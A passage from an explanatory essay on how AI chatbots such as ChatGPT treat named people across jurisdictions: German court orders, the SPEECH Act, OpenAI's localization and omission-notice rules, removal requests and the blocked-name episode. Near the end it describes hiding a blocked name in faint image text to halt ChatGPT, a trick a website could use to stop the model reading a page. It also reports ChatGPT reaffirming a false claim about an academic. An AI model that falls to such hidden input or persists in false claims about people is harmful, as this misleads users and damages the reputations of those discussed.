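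Google asked the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) to limit any order to Germany. The court refused in a single sentence near the end of the judgment, reasoning that the EU rules that gave it jurisdiction also require other EU countries to recognize its decisions. That is a good reason for the order to protect the publishers throughout the EU, but it doesn't explain why Google should have to suppress the same overview in the United States. The judges did not discuss any country outside the EU, so the refusal is weak evidence that they meant to issue a worldwide ban.

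### American resistance

American legislators began resisting foreign speech rules well before today's chatbots existed. In a book, the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld accused the Saudi businessman Khalid bin Mahfouz of financing terrorism. Her publisher did not sell the book in England, but buyers there ordered 23 copies online, and in 2005 an English court ordered her to pay damages. New York changed its law in response, and Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010.

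The SPEECH Act allows an American court to enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the claimant would also have won under American law. The foreign court's jurisdiction over the defendant must also meet American standards, and a judgment against an online service must be consistent with Section 230. An American defendant can ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable. In 2013 a federal appeals court relied on the Act when it refused to enforce a Canadian judgment against a blogger in Mississippi.

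A German judgment that made an AI company prove its model's statement true would probably fail the SPEECH Act's first test. But the Act gives little protection to a company with offices and customers in Europe, because a German court can fine it without American help. The Act protects a small developer with no European business much more.

The federal government went further in 2025. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor Americans. In August, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign rules could break the law against unfair and deceptive practices. In December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that had supported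 Renate Künast in her case. Wyoming's proposed GRANITE Act would let people sue foreign governments over censorship orders, although federal law generally shields foreign states from such suits.

Ferguson was particularly concerned that companies might apply foreign rules to everyone because this would be simpler. His warning makes a single strict worldwide default riskier and different behavior by country more attractive. The action against HateAid is harder to justify as protection for Americans, since the group mainly helps people in Germany use German law.

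### OpenAI's rules on local law

OpenAI tries to keep facts the same everywhere while making exceptions for local law. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. Developers and users can't override this rule.

When a law requires the model to leave out something the Model Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also identify anything it has added because of a legal requirement.

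In its localization statement of February 6, 2026, OpenAI described a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Taken alone, the company's commitment to keep the balance of facts the same everywhere would not allow the model to mention a conviction to a user in Austin and omit it for a user in Munich, because the omission changes what the user learns. However, the Model Spec exempts legal compliance from its limits on localization. The model can therefore adjust its tone to local preferences, but omitting a fact in only some countries requires a legal reason.

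This distinction could stop a government from getting what it wants merely by expressing a wish. It may soon be tested in the United Arab Emirates. On the day OpenAI published its statement, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, a firm chaired by the Emirati president's brother, on a version for the country's government. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's.

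OpenAI may not have agreed to what its customer hoped for. It also planned to keep offering the global version in the Emirates, with notices where the law restricts an answer. But its commitment on the balance of facts applies to products it offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, developers and organizations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, so the commitment might not cover a version built for a government.

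### A notice that gives away a past

Disclosing that information was left out is a good rule when the omission is censorship, but it can defeat a rule that protects a private person. Suppose a user in Munich asks about the bookkeeper there, and the model replies that it has left out information about a criminal conviction because of European data protection law. The notice follows OpenAI's instructions exactly, but it reveals the conviction, and the user may imagine a crime worse than fraud.

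A vaguer notice helps only if it also appears where nothing is missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of the private people whom users ask about have an old conviction. If the notice appears only when the model has withheld one, everyone who sees it can be certain. If the company also adds the notice to a random 10 percent of the other answers, the chance that a person with a notice has a conviction is

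0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

That is still more than eight times the original 2 percent, and enough to deter an employer. If the notice appears on every answer about a private person, it reveals nothing about that person, and the chance stays at 2 percent.

In Europe, Google similarly shows a notice about possible removals for most searches for a person's name. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities accepted such notices only if users could not tell from them that a particular person had asked for a removal.

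An AI company could likewise tell users in Europe that its model generally leaves old convictions and health details out of answers about private people. This would tell users less than OpenAI's rule requires, because they wouldn't learn whether anything was missing from a particular answer. A notice about the particular answer is better when the person is a minister, because voters should know if a law stops a model from repeating an accusation about the minister's conduct in office.

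OpenAI could also avoid the problem by treating old convictions as sensitive under its worldwide privacy rule. OpenAI requires notices only for omissions that go beyond the Model Spec, so the model could leave out the conviction without a notice, but it would then do so in Texas too.

### Laws that protect rulers

The most serious objection to following local law is that once a company has built a way to remove facts for users in Germany, it can use the same method in Thailand, and it can no longer tell Thai officials that its product doesn't allow this. Those officials could also point to section 188 and ask why Germany may give politicians special protection when Thailand may not protect its king.

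The argument from democratic authority is a partial reply. In August 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the most seats in the 2023 election, because it had campaigned to amend the lèse-majesté law, Article 112. If a court can dissolve a party for proposing to change a law, the law's survival is weak evidence that the public supports it. However, a company that relied on this reply would have to judge how democratic each country is, and it would have commercial reasons to judge generously.

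Applying the law of the user's location limits some of the damage, because it confines Article 112, Thailand's lèse-majesté law, to users in Thailand. If models instead followed the law of the place where the person discussed lives, Article 112 would also restrict what a model could tell a student in Canada about the Thai king.

Restricting answers only in Thailand would still hurt people there, but refusing to comply could leave them without the service at all. In 2020, after the Thai government threatened legal action, Facebook blocked users in Thailand from a group with more than a million members that discussed the monarchy. Facebook said it would challenge the demand in court. A company in that position can argue that a restricted service is better than none, which may be true for someone asking about medicine or tax. The argument is weaker for someone who relies on the service to learn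 about their government.

Companies could refuse to comply with laws that fail the UN Human Rights Committee's standards. A company that rejected Article 112 on this ground would have to be ready to reject section 188 too, because a test that excluded only non-Western laws would deserve little trust.

OpenAI has a basis for such refusals. Its models should follow local law only as far as this fits its highest principles, which include not letting its models erode participation in civic processes. A ban on criticizing a head of state plausibly erodes that participation. But OpenAI also expects its models to leave out content when the law requires it, and the Model Spec doesn't explain how to tell an acceptable omission from one that erodes civic participation.

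A company could also wait for a binding court order that identifies particular content. An order leaves a record, can be appealed, and keeps nervous staff from removing more than the law demands. But this policy would not stop a court like the one in Nanjing, which imprisoned the blogger Qiu Ziming, from ordering removals. The Munich bookkeeper would also have to sue, perhaps in public, before the model left out her conviction.

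Disclosure helps users in Thailand more than it helps the bookkeeper. A user who learns that a model left out criticism of the king because of the law can look for it elsewhere. But a notice doesn't supply the criticism, and a government can ban notices too.

Country-specific limits on what a model says about people work better if they depend on whom a law protects. A company could apply ordinary privacy rules for private people without waiting for an order. For criticism of someone in power, it could withhold material only after receiving a binding order and checking the law against human rights standards, and then tell users specifically what it had removed. The company would not have to rank countries by how democratic they are, but it would have to be prepared to disobey some orders or leave a country.

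### Where country rules leak

Geoblocking (changing or withholding content based on the country a user appears to be in) has never worked perfectly. In a 2000 case about Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's auction site, experts told a French court that IP addresses could identify about 70 percent of users in France. Location services have improved since then, but anyone can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country.

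A country-level block can protect a private person even if some people get around it. Most people who idly look up a neighbor won't turn on a VPN, and the CJEU asked Google only to discourage people from getting around its removals. A stalker may use one, so a home address needs protection everywhere, whatever the local law. When the blocked material is political criticism, it is good that people can get around the block, since this lets people in Thailand read what their government has tried to hide.

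When developers access a model through a programming interface, its provider may not know which country the users are in. A company in Texas might use OpenAI's model in a recruitment service whose customers include employers in Munich. The requests reach OpenAI from the Texan company's server, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model cannot determine whether such an application has a user separate from the developer. OpenAI could require developers to pass on each user's country, but it would have to trust them to report it correctly.

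If a model's weights are public, people can run it on their own computers without any company checking where they are. Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media, especially as models become small enough to run on phones. Dissidents could distribute versions that question their rulers. Someone investigating a neighbor would benefit less, because they would usually still need web search. Privacy rules would therefore be more effective if they applied to search services rather than to the model itself.

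Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, make location even harder to determine. An agent working for a user in Munich may run on a server in Virginia, search from there, and pass part of the work to another company's agent. Its IP address shows the server's location, not the user's. A company could attach the user's country to the task and require every other service involved to respect it. That would work for a profile that the user reads in Munich. But if a user in Austin has an agent compile the profile and email it to an employer in Munich, the agent would also have to consider the recipient's country.

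## Settings chosen by the user or by the person discussed

A company that lets people choose their own settings doesn't have to work out which country anyone is in or impose one culture on everyone. Adults differ within countries as well as between them. With settings, a Dane who enjoys cruel satire and an American who hates it can each have the model they prefer, even if most people around them disagree.

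Without settings chosen by the user or the person discussed, a few people decide for everyone how AI models talk about people. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "tyranny of the crowdworker" because the raters are few and mostly live in the United States. In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in one Anthropic project, about 20 people supplied 80 percent. Those projects are several years old, but *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) says that a few developers and researchers still usually dictate the norms.

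Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build models that serve people with differing values. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three approaches. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, or adopt the values a particular user asks for. User settings take the last approach. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) offers a mathematical argument for it, using a game in which AI providers with their own aims serve users with differing preferences. If the providers can't tell users apart, adding one user can destroy a guarantee that existing users had, because a provider may change its answers for everyone to suit its interest in the newcomer. The game doesn't include people whom users merely ask about.

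### The missing party

The main objection to user choice is that defaults about named people protect someone other than the user, so they protect little if the user can switch them off. User settings therefore can't determine what a model reveals about people's private lives or whether it accuses them of crimes.

These defaults protect someone other than the user when they cover home addresses and invented crimes, but much less so when they cover tone. This protective role is easy to overlook. Kirk and colleagues divide the effects of personalization into those on individuals and those on society, but the individuals are mostly users, who may become dependent on a model or find their biases reinforced. A woman whose neighbor asks a model for her running route fits neither group well. OpenAI's Model Spec lists among its highest principles a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy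 in their interactions with AI", which, read literally, covers only people who interact with AI, though its separate privacy rule does protect others.

A privacy setting that users can turn off still prevents many casual lookups, because most people never change a default. Suppose 1,000 people idly look up a neighbor and 50 of them would bother to turn the setting off (the figures are invented). The setting prevents the other 950 lookups, which matters if the harm is embarrassment that grows with each person who learns of an old conviction. It does almost nothing against a stalker, who will be among the 50. The objection that a removable protection is worth little is therefore decisive for addresses and daily routines, where one determined user can do most of the damage.

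It also doesn't apply to users who want a stricter model. Someone who would rather not learn about other people's illnesses can increase the protection, and the person discussed loses nothing.

Hardly any user wants a false accusation, but users differ in how much they mind a guess. A wrong guess about a film's release date affects the user who asked, but a wrong guess about whether a neighbor has a criminal record mostly harms the neighbor, so a user's preference for quick answers doesn't justify guessing in that case.

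Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control over personalization. States or bodies such as the European Union would set restrictions that providers and users can't change, providers could add their own, and users would choose within what remains. Protections for the person discussed belong in the first two tiers. The proposal is sensible, but someone still has to decide what those tiers contain and which state's restrictions apply, so it can't replace a worldwide default or country rules.

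### Whether a private answer harms anyone

A defender of user choice could reply that an answer in a private chat harms nobody, since only one person reads it. OpenAI made a legal version of this argument in Canada, claiming that privacy law does not cover answers users generate for personal or domestic purposes. Four Canadian regulators rejected that claim in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They held that the exemption for domestic purposes protects individuals, and that OpenAI is an organization running a commercial service.

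The regulators also explained how a private answer can do harm. A mistake about someone matters little in a wedding speech, but a person assessing job or housing applications may reject an applicant because of it, and the applicant may never find out what the model wrote. OpenAI's policies allowed customers to use ChatGPT to support such decisions if a human reviewed them.

In American law, an answer to a single user can be defamation but is seldom a disclosure of private facts. European data protection law sets no minimum audience. German law leaves some room for private insults. In 1994 the Constitutional Court sided with a woman who had insulted prison staff in a letter to her imprisoned brother, reasoning that people need to be able to speak freely with those closest to them. The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect, because a chatbot is not a close relative and its maker may store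 the conversation. Still, a user who asks for a rude poem and shows it to nobody is closer to that woman's position than to that of Jan Böhmermann, who read his poem on television.

### What users can choose

Tone and bluntness are good things to let users set. One user may want to read that a mayor "broke her promise on housing", and another that she "has not yet met her target". If the facts are the same, the mayor has little reason to complain about either.

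Letting users set the point of view is riskier. OpenAI allows this, so two neighbors could get opposite portraits of the same mayor. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalized content can create echo chambers and fragment public debate. A user may also forget an old setting and mistake a hostile portrait for a neutral one. It would be better to make users ask for a one-sided account each time.

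Under OpenAI's Model Spec, personalization in products such as ChatGPT should not override anything above the weakest level of rules, and the default against abuse is one level higher. On this reading, a saved preference could make the model blunter, but a user who wants it to abuse someone would have to say so.

The objection doesn't rule out user settings for private satire either. A company can let users decide how crude a poem about a politician may be, since an unpublished poem does the politician little harm, and a user who posts it can be held responsible in court. This reasoning doesn't apply to Grok's public replies on X, because the taste of the person who asked shouldn't determine what everyone else reads.

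Users can reasonably choose how a model shows uncertainty, for example with percentages, links beside each claim or a short note. They shouldn't be able to hide uncertainty about a claim that someone committed a crime or has a disease. The Canadian regulators tested older versions of ChatGPT and found the general warning in small grey type at the bottom of the screen. When they questioned a false claim that an academic had worked on a project, ChatGPT reaffirmed it. A user who had turned off every caveat would have even less reason to check.

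### Journalists, historians and background checkers

Some people have professional reasons to ask for personal information that a model withholds by default. A company could verify that a user is a journalist, a historian or a licensed background checker and then give that user fuller answers. OpenAI would first have to change its privacy rule, which makes no exception for particular kinds of users.

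Two laws offer precedents for this kind of access. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for data from very large platforms, and a national authority rather than the platform decides who qualifies. Under the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, a background check company may supply a report only for purposes the Act allows. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to get a report and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The American law does more for the person discussed, who learns of the report and can dispute it.

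It is hard to tell from a user's profession why they are asking about someone. The same reporter might look up a corrupt official and a former girlfriend. The company would need to record a reason for each request, and a government might demand those records to find out who is investigating its ministers. It is also hard to decide who is a journalist. The United States doesn't license journalists, and EU law may count a private person's video as journalism. Requiring a letter from an employer would favor large newsrooms over freelancers.

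Most people with a good reason to ask are not professionals. In the invented example of 1,000 questions about old convictions, the selective policy lost 120 useful answers. If journalists, historians and background checkers had asked 30 of those questions, verified access would restore those 30 answers but not the 90 that tenants and parents wanted. Verified access is most useful for old court cases and archives, where the professional need is clear and a mistake is less dangerous than with a current address.

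### Asking a company to correct or remove something

The person discussed has a better claim than the user to decide how a model handles their personal details. One piano teacher may want strangers to find her address, while another may not. No general rule can anticipate each teacher's preference, but she can tell the company what it is.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, strongly influenced OpenAI's procedure for removal requests. ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand* reports that the Garante insisted on tools for both users and non-users of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* now says that anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company, directly or through an authorized representative, to keep information about them out of answers if it is inaccurate, excessive,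 irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The applicant must supply the information, links to chats that contain it, reasons for the request, and proof of identity such as a government-issued document.

OpenAI then weighs the person's role in public life, the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information, the public interest in it, and its effect on the person. It considers whether the information comes from an official source, whether it concerns a crime or other misconduct, and whether the person was a child at the time. No factor is decisive. European courts ask search engines to make a very similar assessment. The company says it cannot investigate disputed facts and relies on the evidence it receives.

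People outside Europe can also use the procedure to ask OpenAI to correct or remove false information, according to the company's privacy policy for the rest of the world, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The legal claim behind the request depends on the country. A German whose request fails can complain to a data protection authority, while someone in a country without one may have to accept OpenAI's decision. Canadian law has no explicit right to deletion, although people can withdraw their consent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal commissioner conditionally accepted OpenAI's improvements, but the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia held that the improvements could not make up for the lack of consent to OpenAI's use of scraped data.

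The procedure is hard to use because applicants have to know that an answer exists before they can link to it. False answers appear in strangers' private chats, so in practice people have to question ChatGPT about themselves and hope that it repeats the error. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* raises the concern that personalization will mainly benefit users who are good with technology, and the same is likely to be true of this procedure.

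According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI first checks whether its model produces the information. If the information is wrong, the company may try to correct the model with further training. If that doesn't work, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist, and filters then block questions and answers that contain them.

OpenAI acts only if it can establish that the information belongs to the applicant and nobody else, which is often impossible for people with common names. It gave the regulators no figures on how often it can establish this. Someone named Anna Schmidt may get no help, while someone with a rare name gets a complete block.

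OpenAI may also refuse to remove information about public figures. It told the regulators that it identifies them by a significant online presence, generally a Wikipedia page. This test is easy to apply but a poor guide to who has a public role. It could include the victim of a notorious crime who has a page and miss a town councilor who has power over planning permits but no page. The regulators did not have enough evidence to judge how well the test works.

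### The names ChatGPT would not produce

The blocked names drew wide attention in late November 2024, when Reddit users noticed the error at David Mayer's name. Besides Hood and the law professors Turley and Zittrain, Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists David Faber, a television news anchor, and Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer who was then on the Garante's board. By December 3 OpenAI had unblocked Mayer's name, saying that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake, but the other blocks remained. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an American advocacy group, found in April 2025 that ChatGPT still refused to discuss Turley.

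Not everyone whose name ChatGPT blocked had asked for it. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false claims about Hood after he threatened to sue. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that Scorza had apparently made a deletion request under the GDPR, and it describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. But Turley had only written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented, and he said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain said he had made no request. Mark Walters did sue, yet Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would still produce his name. OpenAI declined to discuss individual cases, so outsiders could not tell what rule, if any, it was following.

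People who shared a blocked name had no say in the block. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* describes David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the professor spent his last years dealing with frozen payments and disrupted travel. Nobody has shown that the watch listing caused the ChatGPT block, but both systems wrongly treated a name as if it identified one person. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Blocked names also let strangers interfere with other people's use of ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, stopped a conversation by hiding the name in faint type in an image, and a website could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

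Hood's case raises a different problem because he held elected office. His lawyer told Reuters that reputation was central to his role (Fortune, 2023). A mayor with a worse record could have used the same argument and threat to keep that record out of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI also gave users no explanation beyond an error message, and it apparently told Turley nothing. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objected that a company could send people "into the Internet abyss with little recourse or response" because of its own mistake. A specific notice to users can reveal what a private person wants hidden, but notifying the person discussed doesn't carry that risk. A company that blocks someone's name on its own initiative should tell them, if it can reach them, and let them object.

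### Correction, reply and suppression

OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest. For Hood, this would remove the claim that he served a prison term and keep his role in exposing the bribery. The regulators called this a positive development but did not report testing it. Entrepreneur found that, once the block on the name David Mayer was gone, ChatGPT said several people had that name and asked which one the user meant. Asking is better for namesakes than refusing to answer, but a company that wants to protect only one Anna Schmidt has to store enough about her to tell her from the others.

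OpenAI can also respond to a correction request by steering the model to search the web when someone asks about the person it concerns. Its own tests suggest that searching helps, since GPT-5 Thinking's rate of invented facts in biographies was 3.7 percent without search and 1.0 percent with it. But those tests used notable people, and for a private person a search can make the answer worse if a website has repeated the false story.

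An older remedy is the right of reply. French and German press law let people make a newspaper print their answer to what it wrote about them, though the conditions differ. The US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law of this kind in 1974 because the state may not tell editors what to print. An AI company could still offer a reply voluntarily, by letting people submit a short statement that the model cites when it discusses the disputed matter. The model could give the accusation and the reply in the same answer, whereas a newspaper prints the reply days later, when different readers may see it.

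Replies from the person discussed suit real disputes, such as a builder's account of why customers complained, but they are a terrible remedy for an invented crime. ChatGPT should not mention murder at all when asked about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because telling everyone who asks that he denies murdering his sons would spread the false story.

A correction or a reply doesn't help when the information is true and the person wants it left alone. The only useful remedy for a home address or a private person's old conviction is to leave it out, which the company can do by withholding that detail instead of the person's name. Politicians should have to show more than private people do to get information removed. A minister who asks a company to remove a true report about conduct in office should at most be allowed to add a reply.

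All of these remedies affect only future answers. A landlord who read last month that an applicant was a thief will still believe it. ChatGPT can store conversations in users' accounts, so OpenAI could in principle add a correction to the old answer, but it would have to search users' private chats for the applicant's name to find it.
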